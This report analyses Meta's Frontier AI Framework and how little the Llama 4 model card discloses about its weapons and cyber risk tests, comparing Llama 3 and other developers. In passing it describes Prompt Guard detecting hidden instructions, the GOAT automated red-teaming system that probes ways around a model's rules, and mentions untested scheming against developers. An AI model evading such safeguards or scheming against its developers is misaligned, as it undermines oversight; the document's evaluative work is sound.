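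When the framework calls for stopping development, Meta first pauses it and tries to reduce the risk to moderate. Meta also investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe, since each scenario covers only part of the path to it. If Meta finds such barriers, it adds new scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model, which can lower the model's risk rating to high. If it finds none, development stays on hold until Meta has adequate mitigations.

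There is some logic to this, since an attacker who can complete one essential step may still fail at the next. But it allows Meta to change the test after a model has failed it. The definition of critical also depends on the "proposed deployment context", so Meta could avoid stopping by proposing a more limited deployment. It might then continue developing a model for internal use even if that model is too dangerous to publish. That may be reasonable, but it means Meta would stop development much less often than the label "stop development" suggests.

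Meta sets no numerical cut-off for uplift or for performance on the enabling capabilities. AGORA's copy of the framework omits most of the footnotes but keeps two that explain why. In them, Meta writes that the science of evaluation cannot yet provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift" or for how well a model must perform on the enabling capabilities. Experts, including outside ones "where appropriate", make these judgements, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift. In the example of M, Meta would not have to decide beforehand whether 31 challenges out of 40 was enough, or whether saving four days was significant.

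Jackson and colleagues criticise AI companies for using words such as "significant" without defining them, because a company can shift their meaning as its models improve. They also show that some thresholds can be expressed as numbers. Magic, which builds coding models, set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but later removed it. Meta's Cyber 2 scenario refers to flaws that take experts a month or more to find.

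Meta's caution about numerical cut-offs is still reasonable. Glazunov and Brand's re-test of Meta's hacking puzzles showed that the same model can fall on either side of a cut-off depending on the set-up. A company could therefore specify the set-up along with the number, or publish the evidence behind each judgement so that others could challenge it.

### What Meta promised to publish

In Section 2.2 of the framework, on transparency, Meta says it plans to keep "sharing relevant information about how we develop and evaluate our models responsibly", and gives model cards and research papers as examples. It also intends to keep releasing models openly, which it counts as a form of transparency.

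These statements of intent cover kinds of document but do not list what the documents must contain. Meta does not promise to publish a score, name the threat scenarios it tested, or say which of the three levels it assigned to a model, and it gives no deadline. A model card that described Meta's tests in general terms, without any results, would be consistent with section 2.2.

OpenAI and Microsoft promised more disclosure than Meta. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI committed to releasing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each risk category and its reasons for deploying a model. Microsoft said it would share a model's risk classification. Stelling and colleagues gave both companies 75% for reporting risks to the public. They gave Meta 50% because it listed the types of risk it covers and promised model documentation, but gave less detail about what the documentation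 would include.

The Seoul commitments were also broader than section 2.2. Meta had agreed there to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its promises, which included assessing whether models had crossed its thresholds. Signatories could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they would still share the more detailed information with trusted bodies such as their home governments. A laboratory protocol clearly falls under the first exception, but it's harder to see how a statement that a model is "moderate" for CB 1 would fall under either.

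### The line between high and critical

The difference between significant uplift and uniquely enabling a scenario may disappear under the framework's own definitions. An outcome counts as net new if nobody can currently achieve it for a given cost. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 today and a model reduces this to $5,000. The model has provided uplift by making the attack cheaper, but it has also uniquely enabled a $5,000 attack, which nobody could carry out before. By this argument, almost any significant uplift would put a model at the critical level, and almost no models would be at the high level.

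The distinction between high and critical risk holds for Cyber 1 because Meta fixes each scenario in advance and does not redefine it for every possible budget. Cyber 1 requires "complete end to end automation". A model that greatly speeds up the search for a way into a network, but needs a human for the rest of the attack, provides significant uplift without completing the scenario. It is therefore high risk, while a model that automates the whole attack is critical.

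The distinction between significant uplift towards an outcome and the outcome itself is less clear for biology. In the CB 3 scenario, a model helps a group to "meaningfully accelerate" its work on a new agent. Acceleration is a matter of degree, so significant uplift towards meaningful acceleration is very hard to tell apart from meaningful acceleration. CB 1 has a similar problem. If a model raises a small group's chance of success from 5% to 15%, it is unclear whether the group now has "sufficient" ability or is only closer to it.

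Confusing the two levels would do limited harm when Meta decides whether to release a model's weights openly, because it must withhold the model at either level. It would matter more inside the company, where the level determines whether development can continue and how many people can access the weights.

### The meaning of "uniquely enable"

The Center for AI Policy asks whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. Under the fairly strict test in the framework's appendix, a model is critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two rival developers' models can both break into the same network, the attack could occur without either one, so neither model would be critical even though both could carry out the attack.

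In explaining the test, Meta argues that if a model does not uniquely enable a scenario, people cannot use it to bring about the catastrophe, because an essential part of the path is "still a barrier". This is true if the model cannot complete the scenario, but not if both it and another model can, because the barrier is then gone.

"Uniquely" applies to the critical level. Meta must also withhold a model at the high level, where the test is significant uplift, so the strictness of the word does not by itself allow a dangerous model to be released. The high level also partly answers another complaint from the Center for AI Policy, that a model must have all the enabling capabilities before it crosses a threshold. Meta does require all of them before it investigates whether a model is critical, but a model that "significantly enhances performance on key capabilities or tasks" can be rated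 high without having the rest. That rating depends on Meta running an uplift study, and Meta says only that its further evaluations "may include" one.

However, the high level also depends on comparison. Meta defines an uplift study as one in which the control group has resources such as "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". The baseline therefore rises with each new model. Suppose 5% of amateurs succeed at a dangerous task without AI, and each new model raises the success rate by three percentage points. After five models, 20% succeed, four times as many as at the start, although each model added only three points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk grows undetected.

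Meta has a reasonable case for comparing its models with what already exists. If people can download an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding Meta's model prevents little harm and loses its benefits. European transport regulators apply a similar principle when they require new systems to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, though it accepts that a moving baseline may lead to "risk creep". Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind also compares its models with what is widely available, and that Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

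The case is weakest when an open-weight model is compared with a closed one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can withdraw only the closed one. If the closed model blocks hacking requests, or its company later withdraws it, M may become the only model that helps attackers. Meta does not say whether "existing AI models" includes closed ones, or whether it assesses them with their safeguards on.

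A developer can use a fixed baseline. According to METR, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. In its 2026 framework, Meta excludes general-purpose AI from the existing tools it considers when deciding whether an outcome is net new.

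## What Meta said it tested before releasing Llama 4

Meta described its safety work on Llama 4 in the model card and, more briefly, in the launch announcement. Most of the card's safety section is for developers who build products on Llama 4. The tests of whether the model helps with weapons or hacking come near the end, under the heading "Critical Risks". Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by an advocacy group, reports that the card runs 14.5 printed pages, with about one page on these risks.

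### Safety training

The card begins with fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. Meta wanted to save developers work by giving them a model safe enough to use straight away. It combined examples from outside vendors' staff with computer-generated ones, and used language models to pick the best prompts and responses.

Meta says in its model card that it put great emphasis on reducing refusals of harmless requests. It also trained the model on borderline and adversarial prompts, presumably to teach it to tell a harmless question about poisons from a dangerous one. Meta removed "preachy" language too, and offered developers a template for a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. The template tells Llama 4 never to lecture people and not to refuse political and social questions. It doesn't mention weapons or hacking,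 so whether the model refuses requests about them depends on its training and on any filters the developer adds.

Meta also filtered its training data. For an open-weight model, this could matter more than refusal training, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, even if someone removes its refusals. But Meta mentions filtering in the card only for child safety, and says in the launch announcement only that it combined filtering with "other data mitigations". It does not say in either document whether it removed material about dangerous pathogens or malicious code.

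Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for disclosing its post-training safety measures, because the description "a range of techniques" was too vague. It also gave no credit for showing how well the measures worked. Meta could have earned that point by publishing results from the same risk tests before and after safety training.

### Filters outside the model

Meta says in the card that developers should not use Llama 4 by itself, and recommends adding three tools. Llama Guard checks users' requests and the model's replies against a list of hazards. Prompt Guard detects attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules, including instructions hidden in text the model reads. Code Shield screens the code a model writes. Meta builds these tools into its demonstration software, but they are not part of the weights, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. Meta warns on its web page for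 the tools, *Llama Protections*, that no single guardrail can prevent all risks.

### General tests and red teaming

Meta's general safety tests covered common uses, such as chatbots and answering questions about images. Its testers put together adversarial prompts and ran them on systems that combined a Llama model with Llama Guard 3, which filtered prompts and replies.

The results of such a test describe the model and filter together. For example, if a model gives harmful replies to 10 of 100 prompts and the filter blocks nine of them, the tested system fails once, but someone who runs the same weights without the filter gets all 10. Meta published no failure rates for Llama 4 with or without the filter.

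Llama Guard 3 was also not fully suited to Llama 4. Its image version could not classify prompts with several images, according to Meta's description of Llama Guard 3's successor, which Stanford CRFM quotes. Meta had tested Llama 4's image understanding with up to five images, but it doesn't explain how it filtered multi-image prompts in its safety tests.

Meta calls a second group of general tests "capability evaluations". It used them to look for weaknesses that come with particular features, such as long inputs, multiple languages, coding and memorisation of training data, not to test whether a model could help with a catastrophe. Meta writes about "Llama models" in this part of the card, so it is also unclear how many of the tests it ran on Llama 4 itself.

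Meta consults specialists early on about how its models could cause harm, and turns their advice into goals for its red team. It then uses what the red team finds to improve its tests and safety training data. Besides security and content integrity experts, the team includes specialists in content for particular languages and markets. Meta doesn't list biologists or chemists among the team's members, though it may have consulted some when it set the goals.

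Meta says in the launch announcement that GOAT, its automated red-teaming system, handles known areas of risk so that human testers can concentrate on new ones. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system holds conversations in plain language and uses several techniques for getting around a model's rules. The aim is to find out how a model can produce content that violates its safety training. GOAT tests a model's refusals more than its abilities, because an answer can break a rule even if it is wrong or useless.

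### Chemical and biological weapons

In the Frontier AI Framework, "critical" is the risk level at which Meta stops development. In the card, "Critical Risks" is a heading for three areas that received extra attention. The heading doesn't mean that Llama 4 reached the framework's critical level.

The first area is chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials (CBRNE). Meta says it used "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to assess whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase malicious actors' ability to plan or carry out attacks with chemical and biological weapons. It also says it did further red teaming and tested for violations of its content policies "related to this risk area". That additional work may have included nuclear and explosive materials, but Meta describes no test of whether Llama 4 could help someone make or use them, and the framework doesn't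 cover them either.

"Expert-designed" could describe several different tests, such as multiple-choice questions written by virologists or long written answers graded by chemists. Meta might also have repeated its Llama 3 uplift study, which would fit the stated purpose, but its description of the tests does not mention participants or a control group.

"Targeted" is even vaguer, but a later report on a Meta coding model gives one possible meaning. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which uses Llama 4 Maverick as a comparison, divides its chemical and biological tests into public and private ones. Some of the private tests target workflows that "directly map to harmful biological agents" or to stand-ins for them. Meta may have run similar tests on Llama 4 before release, but the card contains too little detail to confirm this.

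### Child safety

The second area is child safety. Meta filtered its training data and had a team of experts assess whether the model could produce harmful material. Meta used their findings for more fine-tuning and red teaming, and extended its tests to cover more languages and several images at once.

The card lists child safety as a critical risk, but it is not one of the catastrophic outcomes the framework governs. This is consistent with AGORA's copy of the framework, in which Meta states that the document does not reflect all the risks it assesses. Meta says its experts assessed child safety risks on the "post trained" model, meaning the version after fine-tuning. It does not say which version it used for the weapons and cyber tests.

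### Cyber attacks

Meta says more about its cyber tests, which assessed whether Llama 4 could enable catastrophic outcomes. It describes three steps:

1. **Threat modelling.** Meta worked through the main ways an attacker might use a model, either to automate an operation or to make human hackers faster or more skilled.
2. **Choosing capabilities.** It identified the specific abilities a model would need for those uses.
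3. **Running challenges.** It found or built exercises that require these abilities, and used them to test Llama 4 and "peer models".

As a hypothetical example, Meta might have considered an attacker who breaks into a company through outdated software. The attacker's model would need to recognise the software version, find a known flaw in it and write code that exploits the flaw. Meta could then build a small network with one outdated machine and see how far each model got. This approach is better than starting with whatever tests are available, because each challenge has a stated connection to an attack. Readers can't judge that connection for Llama 4 because Meta doesn't describe the attacks or the challenges.

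Meta said it focused on whether Llama 4 could automate cyberattacks, find and exploit security flaws, and automate harmful workflows. These abilities seem to correspond to the framework's three cyber outcomes: break-ins, unknown software flaws and fraud. Meta doesn't make the link explicit, though, and "harmful workflows" could cover much more than fraud. The passage in Meta's model card ends with a conclusion on cyber risk, which Microsoft's copy of the card leaves out.

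It is also unclear whether the challenges included CyberSecEval, Meta's own public set of cyber tests. Meta's framework names CyberSecEval as a tool for assessing cyber risk, and the launch announcement names it as a tool developers can use. The model card, however, gives no CyberSecEval results for Llama 4. Outsiders could have used the released weights to repeat any CyberSecEval tests that Meta ran. It would also have been useful to know if Meta used harder tests instead, because the exploitation puzzles had badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo.

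Other companies said more about their exercises. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported testing o3 on 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The challenges were at high school, collegiate and professional levels, and OpenAI also ran two scenarios on a simulated network. Disclosing the difficulty level would be particularly helpful for Llama 4, because Meta's framework lists reliably solving professional-level challenges as an example of a capability that would enable a major break-in.

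### Missing details

| Detail | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests and questions | Not given | Not given |
| Type of test | "Expert-designed" and "targeted" evaluations, plus red teaming | Challenges for three broad abilities |
| Who designed and ran the tests | Unnamed experts designed some of them | Not given beyond "we" |
| Whether people took part as subjects | Not given | Not given |
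| Baseline | Not given | Unnamed peer models |
| Model tested | "Llama 4", without saying which model or version | "Llama 4", without saying which model or version |
| Refusal training and filters during the tests | Not given | Not given |
| Prompts, tools, attempts and further training | Not given | Not given |
| Scores and margins of error | Not given | Not given |

Most of these details appear in a reporting standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, but it does not yet cover uplift studies or red teaming. It came out in August 2025, so Meta could not have followed it in April.

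Meta's competitors did not fully meet the standard either. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave an example question or fully described how it elicited its model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI had reported no dangerous capability tests for the models it examined.

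Two cases from Reed and colleagues show how much a missing detail can matter. On a virology test, OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose one correct answer. When the test's makers required them to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first scores would have missed the improvement. In the second case, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed some improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini had outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

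Meta doesn't say which version of Llama 4 it tested, which is probably the most important missing detail. It released both Scout and Maverick, each as a base model and a fine-tuned one. If testers used a fine-tuned version, refusals could have hidden some of its ability. Testing only Scout would have missed whatever the stronger Maverick could add. The Llama Guard 3 filter could have lowered scores in the same way as refusals. Meta mentions the filter only for its general tests, so there is no good reason to assume that the critical-risk tests used it too, but Meta doesn't rule this out.

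Elicitation matters almost as much. Meta says in the framework that it designs tests to suit a model's planned type of release, "including assessing how its capabilities might be enhanced". For an open-weights model, that should mean testing it with good tools and further training, as an attacker could. Meta doesn't say in the model card whether it did this for Llama 4, and readers can't infer it from the framework, where Meta says it has no fixed set of tests for every model.

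Meta also did not say who outside the company, if anyone, had tested Llama 4 before its release. Stanford CRFM found no named outside evaluators and no code or prompts that others could use to repeat the risk tests. Reed and colleagues give a developer credit for information it withholds if a third party vouches for that information, but Meta named no one who could do so.

The card is much more precise about ordinary performance. Its tables list 18 rows of general benchmark results, with the metric for each and usually the number of worked examples in the prompt. Meta also says it ran all reported evaluations on models in bf16, the uncompressed number format. Meta could have at least given the number of cyber challenges and named the peer models with little risk of helping an attacker.

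For Llama 4, Meta updated its *Responsible Use Guide*, a web page for developers, but the page still directed readers to the Llama 3 research paper for details of the company's safety testing.

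## How Meta's findings compare with its release thresholds

Under the Frontier AI Framework, Meta releases a model only if its risk is moderate, meaning that the model would not provide significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta does not say in the model card whether Llama 4 met this standard, though it could have done so without disclosing any scores. Its conclusion on cyber risk is about enabling catastrophes, which is closer to the framework's test for critical risk. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta describes testing for uplift but doesn't report the results.

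### The cyber conclusion

In the card, Meta (2025) says its cyber tests investigated whether Llama 4 was "sufficiently capable to enable catastrophic threat scenario outcomes". It concludes that the models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". Both phrases are about enabling a catastrophe, which is the criterion for the framework's critical level. But Meta must also withhold high-risk models, and a model needs only to give significant uplift to count as high-risk.

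Taken literally, the cyber conclusion does not rule out that Llama 4 was high risk. Suppose an attack has four essential steps and a criminal group has a 20% chance of completing each one, or a 0.2⁴ = 0.16% chance of completing all four. A model then triples the group's chance on one step to 60%. Many experts would call that significant uplift, but the chance of completing the whole attack rises only to 0.2³ × 0.6 = 0.48%. Meta could reasonably write that this hypothetical model does not plausibly enable a catastrophe, even though its framework would forbid releasing it.

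Meta's statement could be true even of a model that carried out a whole threat scenario, because each scenario is only part of the path to a catastrophe. If other barriers remained, Meta could lower the model's rating from critical to high, but it would still have to keep the model inside the company.

Nothing in the card suggests that Llama 4 was this capable. A reader just can't exclude it from the conclusion Meta chose to publish.

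The word "introduce" is also ambiguous. Meta tested Llama 4 alongside peer models, so it may have meant that Llama 4 added no risk beyond what those models already posed. The framework allows such comparisons, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* makes one explicitly, reporting no "additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". The card's wording could therefore mean that Llama 4 can't do something dangerous, or, very differently, that it can do it no better than its rivals.

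### The missing chemical and biological conclusion

Meta's description of the chemical and biological tests is closer to the framework's rule for release. Meta designed the tests to show whether access to the model would "meaningfully increase" what malicious actors could do with such weapons. If "meaningfully" means about the same as "significantly", the answer separates moderate risk from high. A plain statement that the model would not provide such an increase would have come close to a moderate rating.

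Meta doesn't give one. For Llama 3, it had answered the same question in three words: "no significant uplift".

The omission is not evidence of a bad result. Meta may have found no uplift and thought that releasing the model made this obvious, or its results may have been too mixed to summarise in a sentence. It may also have considered the result sensitive, although saying that it found no uplift would probably not help an attacker.

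Readers can't infer the missing conclusion from the one on cyber risk, because a model can pose different levels of risk in different areas. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, Meta judged that Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, was high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It rated the model's cyber risk as moderate or lower. Meta had revised its thresholds by then, so the levels don't exactly match those of 2025, but a finding on cyber risk alone would have left out the more serious risk.

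Meta came closest to a conclusion on chemical and biological weapons in the framework itself, two months before the card. In AGORA's copy, Meta writes that its listed catastrophic outcomes, which cover these weapons and cyberattacks, "do not reflect current capabilities of our models". It didn't specify whether "our models" included those still in training, such as Llama 4. Like the cyber conclusion, this statement is about catastrophes, so it leaves the question of uplift open.

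### More charitable readings

Meta may have meant more by its cyber conclusion than the literal wording conveys. "Plausibly enabling" is broader than the framework's "uniquely enable", because a model could plausibly enable an attack without being certain to and without being the only model that could. Meta therefore denied more than it needed to in order to rule out critical risk. It also avoided the word "uniquely", which the Center for AI Policy had found unclear, although "introduce" may bring back some of the same ambiguity.

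The phrase might also cover uplift, since in everyday English a person who gives a burglar a great deal of help has enabled the burglary. If Meta used "enabling" this way, its conclusion would rule out high risk as well as critical risk. The card offers some support for this reading, because Meta says it looked for abilities that could make human attackers faster or more skilled as well as abilities that could automate their work.

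However, this reading assumes that Meta used "enable" in its everyday sense, which is broader than the sense in its framework. The framework defines a high-risk model as one that provides significant uplift "but does not enable" any scenario, so Meta distinguishes uplift from enabling there. The rest of the cyber passage uses much of the framework's vocabulary, including "threat scenario", "threat modeling" and "catastrophic". The abilities Meta says it focused on are also mostly things a model would do by itself, and Meta mentions no test in which people hacked with Llama 4's help.

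Alternatively, Llama 4 may have done so badly on the first tests that Meta saw no need for an uplift study, since a model that can barely hack is unlikely to help a professional hacker much. Meta's phrase "sufficiently capable to enable" resembles its description of the framework's first check, the "absence validation test", so Meta may be reporting the result of that test in the card.

Failing to complete an attack alone would be a good reason to rate Llama 4 as moderate risk, but only if it fell well short and the testers had brought out its full ability. A model that narrowly fails might still save an expert days of work. Without scores or a description of the test set-up, readers can't tell whether either condition was met.

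The simplest argument in Meta's favour is that it released the models. The framework permits release only at the moderate level, so Meta must have rated Llama 4 as moderate. This argument has the advantage of covering chemical and biological weapons too. It assumes that:

- the framework applied to Llama 4;
- Meta completed the assessment before the release;
- Meta followed the result.

These assumptions are fairly plausible, since Meta had published the policy two months earlier. But an argument that assumes Meta kept to its policy can't be used to check whether it did. The release is at most evidence of what Meta decided, and readers still can't judge whether the test results justified that decision.

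Meta also didn't state in the release whether Llama 4 was moderate risk before or after mitigation. The level after mitigation matters most for a model on Meta's own servers, but the level before mitigation also matters for downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. Meta reported both levels for Muse Spark, but neither for Llama 4.

### The six outcomes

Meta doesn't name any of the framework's six outcomes in the card. The table matches the card's descriptions to the outcomes as closely as the wording allows, and "inferred" marks a link that Meta did not make.

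| Outcome | Test described in the card | Finding stated | Threshold named |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber 1:** automated break-in at a well-protected company | Challenges on automating cyberattacks (match inferred) | No risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" (application to Cyber 1 inferred) | None |
| **Cyber 2:** automated discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws | Challenges on finding and exploiting security flaws (match inferred) | The same general conclusion (application to Cyber 2 inferred) | None |
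| **Cyber 3:** large-scale automated fraud | Challenges on automating "harmful workflows" (match inferred, and less certain) | The same general conclusion, if Meta counted fraud as a cyber outcome (inferred) | None |
| **CB 1:** known medium-impact weapons in the hands of people with low or moderate skill | Expert-designed and other targeted evaluations of help with attacks (match inferred) | None | None |
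| **CB 2:** known high-impact biological weapons in the hands of highly skilled people | Possibly the same evaluations (inferred) | None | None |
| **CB 3:** new high-impact biological weapons | No test specific to new weapons | None | None |

If the release implies a moderate rating, that rating applies to all six rows, but it too is inferred.

The table counts a single chemical and biological test toward both CB 1 and CB 2, which may be too generous to Meta because the two outcomes involve different attackers. A model that explains basic laboratory technique clearly could help a beginner a lot and a specialist hardly at all, while a model that is good at a narrow problem in virology might help mainly the specialist. Meta refers only to "malicious actors" in the card, so even if it had reported that Llama 4 gave them no meaningful help, readers would not have known which attackers it meant.

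Meta's later assessment of its Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, was more explicit but still incomplete. Meta linked its cyber tests to Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 and its chemical and biological tests to CB 1 and CB 2. It rated the model as moderate for the framework's catastrophic domains as a whole without linking any test to Cyber 3 or CB 3, though readers could at least see these gaps. There may be good reasons for them. For example, a coding model is an unlikely tool for romance fraud.

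### Whether the framework covered Llama 4

All these comparisons assume that Meta's thresholds applied to Llama 4. Meta doesn't mention the Frontier AI Framework in the card's safety section. It says it followed the best practices in its *Developer Use Guide: AI Protections* when developing Llama 4.

The framework's opening section applies it to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but its appendix requires them to "exceed" those models. Llama 4 was forthcoming when Meta published the framework, and Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4* quotes Meta calling Scout and Maverick its "most advanced models yet". That description compares them only with Meta's own models, so they may not have matched the most advanced models from other developers.

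Whether the released Llama 4 models count as "frontier" depends on which models they are compared with. The model card compares them only with Meta's earlier models. A news article, *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, reports that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Meta's benchmarks, but that the much larger Behemoth trailed OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Behemoth trailed those models, Maverick probably did too, so neither released model would count as "frontier" on overall ability.

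Llama 4 could still have been ahead in a particular capability. Scout, for example, accepts up to 10 million tokens of input, a very large amount for a model in April 2025. The framework doesn't specify whether a model has to match the leaders overall or in only one respect, and it doesn't name the models or benchmarks to use, so Meta could have defended either conclusion about whether Llama 4 met the standard.

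Meta's later documents support different answers and don't fully settle whether its framework covered Llama 4. In the change log of its 2026 framework, Meta describes the old definition as covering models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This is the narrower wording from the appendix, and under it Llama 4 was probably outside the framework. However, Meta wrote the change log a year after the release to summarize its revisions. It doesn't discuss Llama 4 there or explain what happened to the broader wording.

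There is better evidence that Meta did use the framework. For the *Meta Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM asked whether Meta had evaluated the risks of its flagship model, Llama 4, before release and had disclosed the results. The answer was a passage from the framework about how Meta assesses residual risk and decides on release. The answer to a question about risk thresholds was only a link to the framework.

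These answers almost certainly came from Meta. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies normally submitted their own reports, and that the index team gathered the information itself for six companies that did not. Meta is not one of the six. It would be odd for Meta to answer questions about Llama 4 with a policy that didn't apply to the model.

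Even so, the passage describes Meta's general practice, and Meta didn't say whether it had followed that practice for Llama 4 or what it had found. Stanford CRFM gave Meta no credit for its answer on risk evaluation because it disclosed no results. It did give credit for the thresholds because Meta had published them, and a company can earn that point without disclosing where a particular model falls.

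Meta's rating of the Code World Model also suggests that the company didn't read the framework's scope narrowly. *CWM* (2025), the model's research paper, places it "within the 'moderate' risk threshold" of the Frontier AI Framework, but describes it as strong for its size and competitive with larger models on some coding benchmarks, not as more capable than the world's best models. If Meta thought the framework was relevant to this model, it would be hard to argue that the much larger Maverick was too weak to need a rating. However, Meta may have applied the framework voluntarily, or broadened its practice after the criticism of Llama 4.

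The coding model's rating can't be applied to Llama 4. Meta judged the model partly by comparing it with Maverick and two other open-weight models, and found it similar or weaker. A model no more dangerous than Maverick adds little risk once Maverick is available, but this doesn't show that Maverick was moderate risk when Meta released it.

Meta probably applied at least part of the framework to Llama 4. The model card's cyber passage uses the framework's terms, and Meta later pointed to the framework when asked about these models. But Meta has not confirmed this or given a risk rating in any statement about Llama 4.

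A defender of the card can argue that the framework didn't cover Llama 4 or that the release shows the models' risk was moderate, but not both. If the framework didn't cover Llama 4, Meta had no duty under it to keep the risk at moderate, but the release is then no evidence that the risk was moderate. If the framework did cover Llama 4, the release implies a moderate rating, which Meta could have published.

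### A finding that would have answered the question

Meta could have mostly explained how its findings compared with its release thresholds in two sentences, without publishing a test question or a score. It would have needed to name the policy, the models and the type of release, give a risk level for each outcome, and state what it had compared the models with. The following example is invented, as Meta published no such finding, and its results may not have supported one.

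> *(Invented example)* We assessed the open release of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick under the Frontier AI Framework. We rated both models moderate for all six catastrophic outcomes, without relying on safeguards that users can remove. Neither model gave attackers at any skill level in our threat scenarios significant uplift over the internet and AI models already available to download.

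## Criticism of the missing results and Meta's case for its approach

Meta published far less about dangerous capabilities for Llama 4 than it had for Llama 3 under nine months earlier. The table compares the two releases.

| | Llama 3 (July 2024) | Llama 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical paper** | Two, one on the whole family and one on cyber tests | None found |
| **Chemical and biological study design** | Uplift study in which teams planned a fictitious attack with or without the model | "Expert-designed and other targeted evaluations", plus red teaming |
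| **Cyber study design** | Simulated phishing, autonomous attacks, exploitation puzzles and an uplift study | Threat modelling, then challenges that Meta does not describe |
| **Participants** | 62 volunteers in the hacking study; no number for the chemical and biological study | Not given |
| **Scores** | Many for cyber; none for chemical and biological | None |
| **Peer comparison** | Named rivals, such as GPT-4 Turbo, for cyber; none for chemical and biological | Unnamed "peer models" for cyber, without results; none for chemical and biological |
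| **Stated conclusion** | "No significant uplift" for chemical and biological attacks; low risk of successful autonomous cyberattacks | No risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes"; nothing for chemical and biological |

Most of the information that Meta published for Llama 3 but left out for Llama 4 was about cyber risk. It included scores, code, the names of rival models and a frank list of weaknesses. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta left out a description of the study and a conclusion. This was a smaller change, because Meta had not published scores in this area for Llama 3 either.

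### The absence of a technical paper

Meta does not appear to have published a technical paper on Llama 4. In September 2025, the OSAI Index listed neither a preprint nor a peer-reviewed paper. In its answers to Stanford CRFM about how it built and tested the model, Meta cites the model card, the launch announcement and other web pages, but no Llama 4 paper.

*The Llama 4 Herd*, which appeared in January 2026, has a title very similar to that of Meta's Llama 3 paper, but it is the independent survey of public information, so it could not have supplied Meta's missing results. The preprint server has since removed its authors' names and lists it as withdrawn.

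Meta had given readers some reason to expect a paper, though it never promised one for every model. In AGORA's copy of the Frontier AI Framework, Meta refers readers to its "Llama research papers" for details of the mitigations in earlier releases.

### What the critics found

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman criticized Meta for saying it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber threats without sharing the results. Amazon drew a similar complaint over its Nova models. For this analysis, Stein-Perlman read each company's latest model card and asked whether the published evidence supported the company's claims, but did not score the companies.

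An earlier post by Stein-Perlman, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, was harsher, calling Meta's tests "probably really bad" and complaining that Meta "won't tell us what it did". The complaint is mostly fair, since Meta outlined its cyber method but gave too little detail for anyone to judge it. The guess about quality is weaker because Stein-Perlman based it on Meta's record, mainly the hacking puzzles that had badly underestimated GPT-4 Turbo. Meta says it found or built challenges for Llama 4, and these may have been better.

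The Future of Life Institute used a more uniform method in July 2025. For each company and type of risk, it recorded whether the company reported any tests, how much detail it gave, and whether it published numbers. It also recorded whether the company compared the results with those of humans or other models and placed them on its own risk scale. For Llama 4, the institute recorded "minimal details" and "no quantitative results" for both weapons and cyberattacks. It found no tests of whether the model could automate AI research or scheme against its developers, though Meta's framework doesn't include either outcome.

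The institute also counted pages:

| Company | Length of model card | Pages on frontier risk tests | Share | Pages on outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 122 | 36 | 30% | 2 |
| OpenAI | 31.5 | 16 | 51% | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 | 8 | 47% | 0.5 |
| Meta | 14.5 | 1 | 7% | None listed |

Page counts are a crude measure of disclosure, because a long report can still omit important information and Anthropic's document covers two models. The count probably overstates Meta's disclosure, since the card's section on critical risks also covers child safety. Its passages on weapons and cyberattacks total fewer than 200 words.

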